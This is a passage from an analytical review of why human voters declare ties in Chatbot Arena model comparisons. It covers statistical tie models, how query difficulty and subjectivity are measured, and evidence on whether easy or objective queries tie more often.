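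The studies also compare different things. Lee averages at least 200 votes into one tie rate for each pair of models, which removes most of the variation between individual queries and voters. Tang and colleagues look at single battles, where all of that variation remains. A correlation of −0.575 means the lead accounts for about a third of the variation in tie rates between pairs. But tie rates don't differ enormously between pairs, so the lead can account for only a few percent of the variation in whether a single battle is a tie.

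Lee's claim that close pairs tie more often is compatible with Tang and colleagues' claim that closeness poorly predicts whether a particular battle will tie. Even among Lee's near-equal pairs, voters chose a winner in nearly four out of five battles.

### Pairs with the same gap but different tie rates

Ameli and colleagues provide the best evidence that something besides the rating gap affects how often a pair of models ties. Their data contain 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% are ties, presumably without both-bad votes.

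A single tie parameter for all models gives any two pairs with the same rating gap the same expected tie rate, and this fitted the votes badly. Giving each pair its own parameter would require far too many, because a hundred models form 4,950 pairs, and some pairs are rarely compared.

Their solution is a factored tie model, which gives each language model a few numbers and calculates a pair's tie parameter from both models' numbers. A language model can then be prone to ties in general, or mainly with certain kinds of opponent. The rank of the factored model determines how many numbers each language model gets.

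The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Ameli and colleagues describe errors in each model's total number of ties falling by orders of magnitude. This is a weak test, because a model with its own tie parameters can match its total almost automatically. For individual pairs, the error on ties fell from 103.5 to 16.8 in the paper's units, a factor of about six.

Some of that gain could be overfitting, which means that the additional numbers describe random quirks of the votes and would be useless for predicting new ones. Ameli and colleagues checked this by fitting their models to 90% of the data and testing them on the remaining 10%. For the Rao-Kupper version, the results on ties in the test data were:

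| Version | Error on ties in the test data |
|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 67.4 |
| Factored, rank 10 | 32.1 |
| Factored, rank 20 | 66.4 |

At rank 10, the factored model halves the error on votes not used to fit it, so pairs of models do differ in how readily they tie. At rank 20 this advantage disappears, which is consistent with overfitting. The improvement is much larger on the votes used for fitting, but the halved error on new votes is a better guide.

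These differences probably come from the models more than the queries. Users do not choose which two models answer, so pairs that are on the site in the same period should receive a similar mix of queries. Two versions of a model from one company may write nearly identical answers and so tie often, while voters may find it easier to choose between a terse model and a chatty one, even if the two have equal ratings.

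Timing could also contribute, since pairs compared in 2023 were judged by different users on different queries than pairs compared in 2024. The factored model shows that the rating gap is not enough to predict ties, but its parameters do not identify which other factors matter.

### Stronger players draw more often

The average strength of two models may affect how often they tie, and there is good evidence of this effect in chess. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games from international tournaments between 1995 and 2007, all between players no more than 200 rating points apart. About 39% were draws. At any given rating gap, draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose, especially among the highest-rated players.

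Glickman suggests that stronger players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans. To allow for this, the paper extends Davidson's formula so that the tie parameter changes with average strength. Leaving out the advantage of playing white, the probability of a draw is

P(draw) = ν e^(βm) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν e^(βm))

Here m is the average strength of the two players and d is the difference between their strengths. If β is zero, average strength has no effect and the formula is Davidson's. If β is positive, two strong players draw more often than two weak ones with the same difference in strength.

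Glickman fitted the full version, which includes the advantage of playing white, to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019. These tournaments are suitable because their players vary widely in strength. The estimate of β was 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138.

Allowing the draw rate to vary with average strength improved the fit substantially. The full model scored 43,821 on a standard measure that penalises additional parameters, and the same model with β fixed at zero scored 44,553. Lower scores are better on this measure, and statisticians usually treat a difference of 2 or 3 as meaningful.

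The effect is moderate. Ignoring the advantage of playing white, two players rated 1500 draw about 24% of their games, two rated about 1850 draw 28%, and two rated about 2200 draw 34%. The paper gives 49% for the players rated about 1850, instead of the 28% that Glickman's formula gives, because its calculation raises their strength in the draw term but not in the terms for winning and losing.

This is an imperfect analogy for language models because models in a battle do not affect each other as chess players do. But strong models also make fewer mistakes. If two of them convert a recipe from cups to grams, both will probably get it right, so the voter will have little reason to prefer either. Two weak models with the same rating gap are more likely to give one right answer and one wrong one.

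If we exclude battles in which both models fail and consider a single query, the examination model's formula for ties becomes Glickman's with β equal to 1. Raising both models' ratings by 174 points then multiplies the odds of a tie against a decisive vote by 2.7. In the US Open chess games, the same increase multiplies the odds by 1.13. Real battles involve a mixture of queries, and voters care about more than correctness, so the effect for language models should be well below 2.7, though it could still be larger than in chess.

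Pooling plain ties with both-bad votes, as Tang and colleagues probably did, would hide much of this effect. Stronger pairs should get more plain ties because both models succeed more often, but fewer both-bad votes because both fail less often. The combined tie rate could therefore change little even if average strength had a large effect on each kind of vote.

Voters also changed over time, so comparing early models with later ones does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that both-bad votes made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved greatly. A fair test would compare pairs of strong models with pairs of weak models from the same months and with similar rating gaps, and would count plain ties separately from both-bad votes.

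## How a query's difficulty and subjectivity are rated

To find out whether ties come from the query, researchers have to compare easy queries with hard ones, and questions of fact with matters of taste. Chatbot Arena's users don't label their queries this way, so researchers have relied on ratings by language models, records of which models failed, and users' votes. These methods measure different things and can give very different results for the same query.

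### A language model's opinion

The quickest method is to ask a language model for a score. Tang and colleagues drew 3,000 battles from their set of text models and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, rate each query's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Their finding that ties are more common at a score of 0 depends on these ratings. The paper does not include GPT-4.1's instructions or compare its ratings with human ones, so a difficulty of 3 could mean that a query is hard for an ordinary person, a specialist or a language model.

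Exams offer a way to check such scores, because their publishers know how many students got each question wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models the questions and correct answers from four exams and asked how difficult the questions were. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between its scores and the students' results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Its correlation for medical licensing questions was 0.30. The newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

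GPT-4.1's difficulty scores were even worse at predicting its own mistakes. Given one question that it got wrong and one that it got right, the chance that it had rated the first as harder was 57%, barely better than a coin toss. This matters because the theory that easy queries cause ties is about whether models succeed, which students' results show only indirectly.

The method may work better on Chatbot Arena than these results suggest. Exam questions are fairly similar to each other, whereas Arena queries range from greetings to research problems. A model that cannot rank 600 medical questions by difficulty may still be able to tell that a proof is harder than a greeting.

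Scores at the easy end also seem more reliable than the average correlation suggests. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to sort reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. The percentages in the paper imply these counts for the 217 test questions, of which 77 were easy:

| Model | Questions it called easy | Of those, actually easy |
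|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 42 (84%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 180 | 74 (41%) |

GPT-4.1 was usually right when it rated a question easy, but it failed to identify almost half of the easy questions. GPT-5.4 rated nearly every question easy, including 37 of the 65 hard ones. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a very capable model fails to identify what students find difficult. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result by Brant and colleagues, in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question Brazilian exam. Repeating the study by Tang and colleagues with a newer model therefore might not improve the ratings.

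GPT-4.1's agreement with the real difficulty levels also varied with its randomness setting. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.58 with randomness turned off and 0.45 at the default. Tang and colleagues do not report which setting they used.

More detailed instructions may not help much. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, had Claude Opus 5 study hundreds of medical questions of known difficulty and write a guide to what makes them hard. Twelve models then rated new questions with and without the guide. They used more of the scale with the guide, but did not consistently rank the questions more accurately by difficulty.

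Asking which of two questions is harder may work better than asking for a difficulty score. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment by Raina and Gales on 658 reading questions. ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons had a correlation of 0.40 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.18 for its direct scores. A Bradley-Terry fit can turn such comparisons into a difficulty scale, just as it turns votes into ratings for models.

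### Seven criteria and an expert filter

Chatbot Arena has its own difficulty label, based on a checklist. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, had the language model Llama-3-70B check over a million queries against seven criteria:

- **Specificity:** the query asks for a specific output.
- **Domain knowledge:** it covers one or more specific fields.
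- **Complexity:** it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables.
- **Problem-solving:** the model has to solve a problem actively.
- **Creativity:** the task calls for some creativity.
- **Technical accuracy:** the answer has to be technically accurate.
- **Real-world application:** the query relates to practical use.

A query's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets. About 20% of the queries scored 6 or 7, which counts as "hard".

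Not all the criteria measure difficulty. Complexity and problem-solving probably do, but an easy query like "what is cake" earns a point for real-world application. A specific query may be easier than a vague one, because it makes clear what the user wants. Creativity has more to do with taste than with difficulty. The checklist gives every criterion the same weight, without testing which ones predict failure. Xiong and colleagues describe a more careful version by Razavi and Powers, who had a language model rate school questions on a list of features, then used real difficulty data to learn how much each feature should count. The correlation with real difficulty reached 0.87, though only for primary-school mathematics and reading.

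The cut-off of 6 also mixes difficulty with subjectivity. A hard query can miss only one criterion, so a request for a poem that needs no technical accuracy has to meet all the others, including problem-solving and domain knowledge, and few such requests will. In Li, Chiang and Dunlap's examples, a request for the opening of a short story scores 3, while the integral of e^(−x²) over the real line, a standard textbook exercise, scores 6. If hard queries have fewer ties than others, the reason could be their difficulty or their technical subject matter.

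Language models also disagree about which queries meet the criteria. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the company compared the labels of two candidate models with reference labels from four larger ones, counting a query as hard if at least two of the four did. The last column below, agreement corrected for chance, follows from the published figures:

| Label | Labelling model | Accuracy | Share of reference cases found | Agreement beyond chance |
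|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Llama-3-70B | 73% | 49% | 0.41 |
| Hard | DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Creative writing | DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 86% | 0.85 |

A model that labeled every query "not hard" would have been right 59% of the time, because about 41% of the test queries were hard according to the reference labels. Llama-3-70B's accuracy of 73% is only 14 points higher. It missed half of the hard queries, so its "not hard" group contains many of them, and any real difference in tie rates between the two groups will look smaller. The reference labels also came from language models, so the test shows only that models agree with each other to some extent.

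LMArena later switched from Llama-3-70B to DeepSeek-V3 for labeling queries, which makes trends difficult to interpret. The share of queries labeled hard rose from about 20% in 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. On the same queries, DeepSeek-V3 applies the label about 1.2 times as often as Llama-3-70B, so the switch alone would raise 20% to about 24%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from changes in the queries.

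LMArena added a stricter filter, Arena Expert, on November 5, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. DeepSeek-V3 reads the query, but not the answers, and judges whether it shows the reasoning and framing of an expert in its field. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* reports that 5.5% of queries pass this filter and that 3.8% are both expert and hard. Nearly a third of the expert queries are not hard by the seven criteria, and the overlap is only about twice what chance would produce.

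Arena Expert seems to identify who is asking more than how difficult the question is. One query that passed was a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. The material is advanced, but many textbooks cover it. Hard queries that did not pass include one about algae in an aquarium and one about calculating dates in Python. LMArena checked its instructions to DeepSeek-V3 on some Arena data but gives no accuracy figures. It expects the labels to be noisier than human experts' labels. Its main evidence that expert queries are more demanding is that the top models' ratings are further apart on them.

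### Which models fail

Researchers can also measure a question's difficulty by its failure rate, the share of many models that get it wrong. This measure is the closest to the theory that models tie when both succeed. But someone has to decide what counts as failure, and some tasks, such as writing a cover letter, have no obvious pass mark.

A failure rate also depends on which language models were tested. The Rasch model corrects for this by estimating the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, so a question that only weak models attempted does not look harder than it is. If every model answers every question, though, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates do. More elaborate methods from the same family, item response theory, also account for which models failed each question.

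The questions that models fail are often not the ones that people find difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues estimated difficulty from the answers of their 21 models and compared it with the students' results. The correlation was only 0.13 for medical questions and 0.39 for mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 for mathematics problems, using the answers of 35 models and human ratings of difficulty. One reason is that many exam questions are now too easy for models, and failure rates cannot rank questions that almost every model answers correctly. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models.

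*RankLLM* (2026) found much closer agreement. Its difficulty estimates, based on model failures, matched the consensus of 20 human evaluators 90% of the time when the models ranged from very small to very large, but 39% to 64% of the time when the models were similar in size. A mixed group works better because some of its models fail even on fairly easy questions. The 90% figure does not contradict the low correlations, because the evaluators judged how hard the questions seemed, while the exam data record how many students failed.

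Human difficulty ratings can be just as poor at predicting models' failures. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), annotators rated questions about the European Union's AI Act, and their ratings had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how often eight AI systems gave the wrong references.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models could both affect ties. Two models could correctly answer a medical question that baffles students, while the voter is unable to judge either answer. If that battle ended in a tie, a single difficulty score would not show why.

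### The share of both-bad votes

Both-bad votes also record failure, and they need no answer key, so they work for cover letters as well as mathematics. However, they don't give a score for a single query. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that the same query is almost never asked again, even of a different pair of models.

Researchers can instead calculate the share of both-bad votes for a group of similar queries, such as those about tax law. With 100 battles and a true share of 17%, the observed share will usually fall between about 10% and 24%, so estimates for small groups are imprecise. The statistical model of Frick and colleagues, described earlier, can estimate the probability of a both-bad vote for a single query, but it learns to do this from votes on other queries.

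The share of both-bad votes also depends on the models and the voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that it falls when stronger models are on the site and rises when voters become more demanding. Voters may also reject two answers because both models refused a request they could easily have fulfilled. Arena treats refusals as a separate problem and has a leaderboard that excludes battles in which a model declined to answer. Conversely, two wrong answers will not get a both-bad vote if they convince the voter.

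Using both-bad votes as a measure of difficulty to explain ties can also be circular. If an analysis counts both-bad votes as ties, queries with many of them will have a high tie rate by definition. If it counts them separately, each both-bad vote leaves one fewer battle that could have been a plain tie. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating difficulty from one set of battles and counting ties in another.

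### Two queries scored each way

These methods disagree most clearly on individual queries. The trivial query "hello" meets none of the seven criteria. It used to be so common that the site limited the most frequent queries to 25 copies each. Li, Chiang and Dunlap report that this removed 8.6% of all votes.

One example of an expert query, from LMArena's post on Arena Expert, is a probability problem about a tree that branches in two at every node, forever. Each node independently gets a 0 with probability p and a 1 otherwise. The user asks for the value of p, to ten decimal places, at which the probability that some endless path down the tree contains at most one 1 is 1/2. The problem reduces to the equation 3p³ − 10p² + 12p − 4 = 0, so the answer is 0.5306035754.

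Only some of the scores below are published. The others, marked with an asterisk, are what one would expect from the way each method works:

| Method | "hello" | The tree problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's score from 0 to 5 | 0* | 4 or 5* |
| Seven criteria | 0, not hard | 5 at most, not hard |
| Arena Expert | Not expert* | Expert |
| Failure rate | Close to zero* | High for models of 2023, low for the best models of late 2026* |
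| Both-bad votes | Few* | Many if both models fail and the voter can tell* |

LMArena labels the tree problem as expert but not hard, so the seven criteria put it in the same group as "hello". The problem is clearly specific and complex, so it probably lost points for having no practical application or creative element. Yet the textbook integral got a point for real-world application. An analysis based only on the hard label would count the tree problem among the easier queries on the site.

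### Difficulty changes with the models

A query can become easy without anyone changing a word of it. Suppose that its difficulty is 2 on the Rasch scale, and that the two models in each battle have the same ability. As in the earlier calculations, the voter picks the successful model when only one succeeds:

| Ability of both models | Both fail | Only one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
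| 0 | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9% | 91% |

When the models are weak, this query mostly gets both-bad votes. As they improve, it gets more decisive votes, and eventually nearly all of its battles are plain ties. A single tie rate for "hard queries" from 2023 to 2026 would average over all three stages.

Failure rates fall as models improve, and the share of both-bad votes should fall too unless voters raise their standards. The seven criteria depend only on a query's wording, so a query rated hard in 2024 is still rated hard in 2026, even if every current model can answer it. GPT-4.1's scores don't change either, and it is unclear which models they apply to. To know whether a query was easy for the two models in a battle, researchers therefore need a measure of difficulty for models of that strength.

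### Subjectivity

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues give "When was Netflix founded?" as an example of a purely objective query and "What should I name my child?" as a purely subjective one in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026). Most queries are somewhere in between. Another of LMArena's examples, which asks how to enforce an adjudication order in India, has correct and incorrect answers, but choosing between two correct ones is still partly a matter of taste.

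#### A score or a checkable answer

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score subjectivity on the same 0 to 5 scale as difficulty. These scores are harder to check than the difficulty scores because exam boards don't publish subjectivity ratings for their questions. They may also depend on the wording of the instructions. Blumer and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of names, numbers and fictional cities, using 50 versions of the same question, and found that small changes in wording affected the choices. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Rating subjectivity is a different task, but it would be sensible to repeat the ratings with several wordings.

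A simpler test is whether the query has a checkable answer. Arena's categories approximate this test. A mathematics query must contain a clear, objective problem, so a request to find a particular derivative qualifies but "Explain what a derivative is" does not. The creative writing category covers stories, poems and jokes, as well as philosophical questions that fact-checking cannot settle. It includes a humorously sarcastic thank-you email but not an ordinary one.

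Language models apply the mathematics and creative writing labels much more consistently than the hard label, with agreement of about 0.85 compared with 0.51. But these two labels leave out most of the site's queries. In the data from mid-2025, 7% of queries were mathematics and 12% were creative writing, so at least 81% were neither. Comparing the two categories can show whether ties differ between the extremes, but not what happens with ordinary requests for advice or code.

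Voters also may not check an answer that can be checked. Anyone can look up when Netflix was founded, but few voters could verify the answer to the tree problem.

#### Disagreement between people

The most direct evidence that a query is subjective is that raters disagree about the same two answers, but detecting disagreement reliably takes many raters. If the population is evenly divided, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time, and five will all agree 6% of the time. Chatbot Arena collects one vote per query, so it cannot measure this disagreement.

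The Infinity-Chat dataset, released with *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), contains open-ended queries and has 25 independent human judgments for each example that people rated. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) used datasets with several annotators per comparison and sorted the causes of disagreement into four groups, only some of which are matters of taste: unclear tasks, the style of the answers, refusals and annotation errors.

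Careless voting can produce the same totals as a difference in taste. Suppose that 25 people compare two answers in each of these cases:

- Everyone reads carefully. Fifteen prefer A and ten prefer B.
- Answer A is better, and everyone who reads both answers can see that. But only five people do so, and the other 20 choose at random.

In the second case, A gets five votes from the careful readers and about ten from the others, so the expected result is also 15 to 10. Asking everyone to vote again could distinguish the two cases. People with a real preference should give the same answer, so nearly all 25 votes would stay the same in the first case. In the second, about half of the 20 careless voters would switch, so only about 15 votes would match.

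Unclear questions cause disagreement too. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies in which people and models marked students' short answers, attributes disagreement between human markers partly to ambiguity and vague marking rules. It also found that this disagreement did not reliably predict how well language models marked the answers.

Some raters are stricter than others, and researchers can correct for this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses an extension of the Rasch model to estimate each rater's expected score for an answer, then measures how far the actual scores are from it. A large average difference means the answer is unusually hard to judge, but the reason could be taste, carelessness or ambiguity. The paper also found that people and language models differ in which cases they find hard to judge, even when they agree about quality.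 Disagreement between language models is therefore a poor substitute for disagreement between people.

Ties are also a problem for this measure. If all 25 people declare a tie, they agree perfectly, so the query counts as objective even if it is a request for a poem. A study that used this measure would find more ties on objective queries partly because of how it defined objectivity. Measuring disagreement only among people who chose a side avoids this, provided that there are enough of them.

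## Whether easy and objective queries produce more ties

If ties come from the query, the tie rate should change with a query's difficulty and subjectivity even when the models stay the same. Tang and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena votes and found more ties on the easiest queries and on the most objective ones, with little difference among the rest. Nobody seems to have repeated the test. Other studies complicate the result because they found that people usually choose one answer over the other even when both are correct.

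### More ties at a score of zero

Tang and colleagues grouped their 3,000 scored battles by GPT-4.1's ratings and calculated the risk ratio of a tie in each group:

| GPT-4.1's score | Risk ratio by difficulty | Risk ratio by subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 1 to 4 | Not significantly different from 1 | Not significantly different from 1 |
| 5 | Not significantly different from 1 | Below 1 |

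Easy and hard queries should go to much the same pairs of models, so closer ratings are unlikely to explain the extra ties. The result fits both of the other explanations. The voter's indifference is harder to rule out than closer ratings, because someone who types a trivial query may also care less about the answers.

How large the effect is depends on the comparison group, which Tang and colleagues do not define. They write only of the risk of "observing a draw versus a win or a loss". If 35% of all battles are ties, a risk ratio of 1.37 could mean any of the following:

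| What the ratio compares | Tie rate on the easiest queries |
|---|---|
| Their tie rate with that of all battles | 48% |
| Their tie rate with that of the other battles, if a tenth of queries score 0 | 46%, against 34% for the others |
| Their ties per decisive vote with those of all battles | 42% |

The second reading is the usual meaning of a risk ratio. Under all three readings, voters preferred one answer in more than half of the battles over very easy queries. The examination model described earlier predicted about 94% ties for such queries, so most voters who see two correct answers must be choosing for some reason other than correctness.

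The easiest queries also raise the overall tie rate only a little. They raise it from about 34% to 35% if a tenth of queries have a difficulty score of 0, and from 31.5% to 35% if three-tenths do. Either way, most ties happen on queries with higher scores, where about a third of battles are ties. Tang and colleagues' broader conjecture, that ties mostly reflect the query's difficulty and subjectivity, is much stronger than this result can support.

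A better measure of difficulty might show a stronger link between easy queries and ties. GPT-4.1's difficulty scores barely predict its own mistakes on exam questions, so many queries with a score of 2 or 3 may be as easy for the models as those with a 0. Such errors would make the link look weaker than it is.

### How precise the result is

Tang and colleagues show their 95% intervals as error bars on a chart, and their text does not give the number of battles with each score. The number matters a great deal. These are approximate intervals for a risk ratio of 1.37, using the second reading above:

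| Battles with a difficulty score of 0 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 to 1.84 |
| 100 | 1.11 to 1.69 |
| 300 | 1.20 to 1.56 |
| 600 | 1.23 to 1.52 |

With fewer than about 45 battles, the result would not have been significant. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from modest to very large.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences. Three of the twelve groups (two scales with six scores each) differed significantly from 1. If the scores had no effect and the groups were independent, three or more groups would differ significantly about 2% of the time. The groups are not fully independent, but all three differences are in the direction that Tang and colleagues' theory predicts.

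#### No U-shape

The hardest queries fit the examination model less well. Their tie rate should be higher if both-bad votes count as ties and lower if they do not, but Tang and colleagues found no significant change.

One possible reason for the missing U-shape is that few queries had a difficulty score of 5. With 50 battles at that score, the tie rate would have to be about a third higher than elsewhere to be statistically significant, and with 200 it would have to be about a fifth higher. GPT-4.1 may also have given a 5 to queries that at least one of the two models could usually answer. The missing U-shape is therefore weak evidence against the examination model, but without it, only the results for easy queries support the model.

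#### Two kinds of tie in one number

Tang and colleagues probably counted both-bad votes as ties. If so, the risk ratio for easy queries probably understates the effect on plain ties, because models rarely fail easy queries, which should reduce both-bad votes. For example, if ordinary queries get 17% plain ties and 17% both-bad votes, easy queries might get 46% of the two combined. If only 5% were both-bad votes, plain ties would be 41%, or 2.4 times their share on ordinary queries.

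The result for objective queries is more ambiguous, because two models' answers can match when both are right or when both make the same mistake. If the extra ties are mostly both-bad votes on difficult sums and trick questions, then similarity between good answers explains few of them. Counting both-bad votes separately from other ties would settle this.

#### One model's labels

GPT-4.1 assigned all the scores, and another model might give a 0 to different queries. For example, the share of queries that LMArena labeled as instruction-following dropped sharply in 2025, largely because LMArena switched to DeepSeek-V3 for labeling.

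Random labeling errors would usually pull the risk ratios towards 1, so they cannot easily explain the extra ties, but systematic errors could. For instance, if GPT-4.1 tends to rate short queries 0, the extra ties may come from short answers that leave voters little to compare. A second labeling model or a sample of human ratings would show how much the result depends on GPT-4.1.

### One effect or two

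Tang and colleagues report difficulty and subjectivity separately, although many queries must score 0 on both. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is very easy and has one right answer. The two risk ratios are almost the same size, so they may partly come from the same battles.

Suppose that 200 of the 3,000 queries score 0 on both scales, 100 only on difficulty and 100 only on subjectivity. Each of the following patterns would then produce a risk ratio of 1.36 on both scales:

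| Pattern | Easy and objective | Only easy | Only objective | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination matters | 52% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Each adds to the other | 49% | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| Either one is enough | 46% | 46% | 46% | 33% |

The first pattern is closest to what we would expect if ties came from two models giving the same correct answer, because one model will often get a hard question wrong. The third pattern would suggest that ties have separate causes, such as bored voters on easy queries and matching answers on objective ones.

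One of the two effects could come entirely from the overlap between easy and objective queries. If only objectivity affected ties, with a risk ratio of 1.35, the overlap would give easy queries a ratio of about 1.22. With 300 battles in the easy group, this is within the 95% interval around the observed 1.37. Difficulty alone could also explain both effects, but only if most objective queries were trivial, which seems unlikely on a site with many questions about code and mathematics.

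A table of tie rates by both scores would do much to separate these possibilities. It should not take much work to produce, because the study's code is public in daemon's repository *lmarena-draws*, which includes a notebook for reproducing the main results. The groups with a 0 on only one scale might be too small for a firm answer, but scoring more of the 106,000 battles would solve that.

### Search, images and code

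Comparing platforms where people ask different kinds of questions is another way to check whether the query affects how often battles end in ties. People who use a model with web search presumably ask for facts more often, so their battles should end in ties more often.

Tang and colleagues give the same range of tie rates, 30 to 40%, for text, search and image battles. This range is too wide to show whether objective queries produce more ties. If objective queries tied 12 percentage points more often than others, and made up 10% of text queries and 40% of search queries, search battles would have only 3.6 percentage points more ties than text battles. We would therefore expect similar rates whether or not objectivity affects ties.

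Code seems to be a good test, because a voter can run it. Lee analyzed votes from BigCodeArena, which runs the code that models write and lets voters try the result. In 41% of model pairs, the decisive votes were within ten percentage points of an even split, compared with 17.6% of the well-sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena.

Lee discarded ties and both-bad votes before calculating the splits, so they do not show that code produces more ties. The samples also differ, because Lee included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes but required 200 on Chatbot Arena, where the pairs with the most votes tend to be lopsided. Lee attributes the close results to voters also caring about readability, efficiency and interface design, and if so, a program that passes every test can still lose.

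### Correct answers without a tie

Studies that ask people about several criteria can show whether equal correctness leads to a tie. The criteria differ in how far they depend on taste, while the query and the two answers stay the same:

| Study | Criterion | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues, English only | Safety | 96.0% |
| | Truthfulness | 85.7% |
| | Relevance | 52.4% |
| | Naturalness | 46.5% |
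| | Overall quality | 13.8% |
| Petrova and colleagues | Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| | Core task and reasoning | 32–39%, depending on age |
| | Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age |
| | Overall winner | 10% |

Ties are more common on matters of fact or performance than on matters of style. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, ties were more common for truthfulness than for naturalness in six of the seven languages, with French as the exception. This supports the idea that people tie more often when a response can be right or wrong than when they can judge it by taste.

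But ties were rare in the overall verdict, which is the kind of judgment Chatbot Arena collects. Of the English pairs, 85.7% tied on truthfulness and only 13.8% tied overall, so at least 71.9% must have had a tie on truthfulness and an overall winner. People who found two answers equally true usually preferred one for another reason. Length may have been one such reason, since annotators who picked a side chose the longer answer about 60% of the time.

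The queries in this study were also fairly easy to judge. Mikhailov and colleagues favored queries that need no special expertise, such as how polar bears stay warm in winter, and annotators rejected any that would take more than 15 minutes to check. If easy queries were enough to produce ties, annotators should have recorded many more ties on overall quality.

One of its examples shows that a short, objective question need not end in a tie either, because one model can get it right and the other wrong. The question asked for Chris Tucker's first film. One model correctly answered *House Party 3*, while the other named *Friday*, then contradicted itself and named *Panther*. The annotator declared a tie on relevance, naturalness and safety, but chose the first answer on truthfulness and overall quality.

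Petrova and colleagues provide similar evidence from conversations that people chose themselves. GPT-4.1 judged that 92.6% of these conversations had largely or fully achieved what the user wanted, and 71.5% were requests for information. If people usually declared a tie when both models succeeded, most of these comparisons should have been ties, but only 10% were. The success score may miss cases where one model failed, though probably not enough to explain so few ties.

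Near-equality between models does not explain the low rate of ties either, because the study's algorithm favored pairs whose result was hard to predict, which should have produced many close matches. Participants were paid, had to exchange at least three messages with the models and typically exchanged about six. They therefore had more text to compare than most Chatbot Arena voters, and perhaps more patience. This fits the third explanation, that many ties come from voters who did not look for a difference.

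These findings are compatible with the extra ties that Tang and colleagues found. Suppose that 34 of every 100 voters call a tie on ordinary queries and 46 do on objective ones. That increase requires only 12 of the 66 voters who would otherwise have chosen a side to decide that two correct answers are equally good. The other 54 can still choose by style or length.

The link between objectivity and ties also seems to depend on what people are comparing. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, in which ties made up 14.4% of judgments on logic, 15.6% on dialectic and 17.6% on rhetoric. Logic is arguably the least subjective criterion, but it had the fewest ties. The differences are small, and the arguments were not answers from language models, but the results suggest that a more objective criterion does not always lead to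 more ties.

### The same queries in seven languages

If a query's difficulty and subjectivity determined the tie rate, the 20 queries that Mikhailov and colleagues translated should have had similar rates in every language:

| Language | Truthfulness | Naturalness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.8% | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| French | 89.3% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Norwegian | 69.0% | 24.7% | 10.9% |
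| Hindi | 46.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Urdu | 43.5% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Yoruba | 28.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

Some of the variation in truthfulness could be real. Models have probably seen much less Yoruba than Spanish, so they may make more factual errors in Yoruba, and an error in only one answer breaks the tie.

However, errors alone cannot explain the 28% tie rate in Yoruba. Five models answered each query, and annotators compared all ten pairs of answers. If every answer were simply true or false, at most six pairs would have a winner, which happens when the answers split two to three. At least 40% of comparisons would then be ties. The annotators must have judged truthfulness by degree or applied the criterion inconsistently.

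The naturalness ratings in French and Spanish are an even clearer sign of annotators' habits. The same five models presumably write both languages fluently, but annotators declared a tie in 95.1% of the French pairs and 12.8% of the Spanish ones. The French and Spanish annotators may have understood "natural" differently. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the study cannot measure how much two people would disagree about the same answers.

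Annotators rejected almost half of the French comparisons and more than half of the Spanish ones, so the remaining French and Spanish pairs differ somewhat. Mikhailov and colleagues also caution against attributing differences between the subsets to language alone. Still, a gap of more than 80 percentage points is hard to explain by different selections of answers to the same 20 queries, and most likely comes from differences between the people who judged the answers.

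### Coding tasks that both models solve

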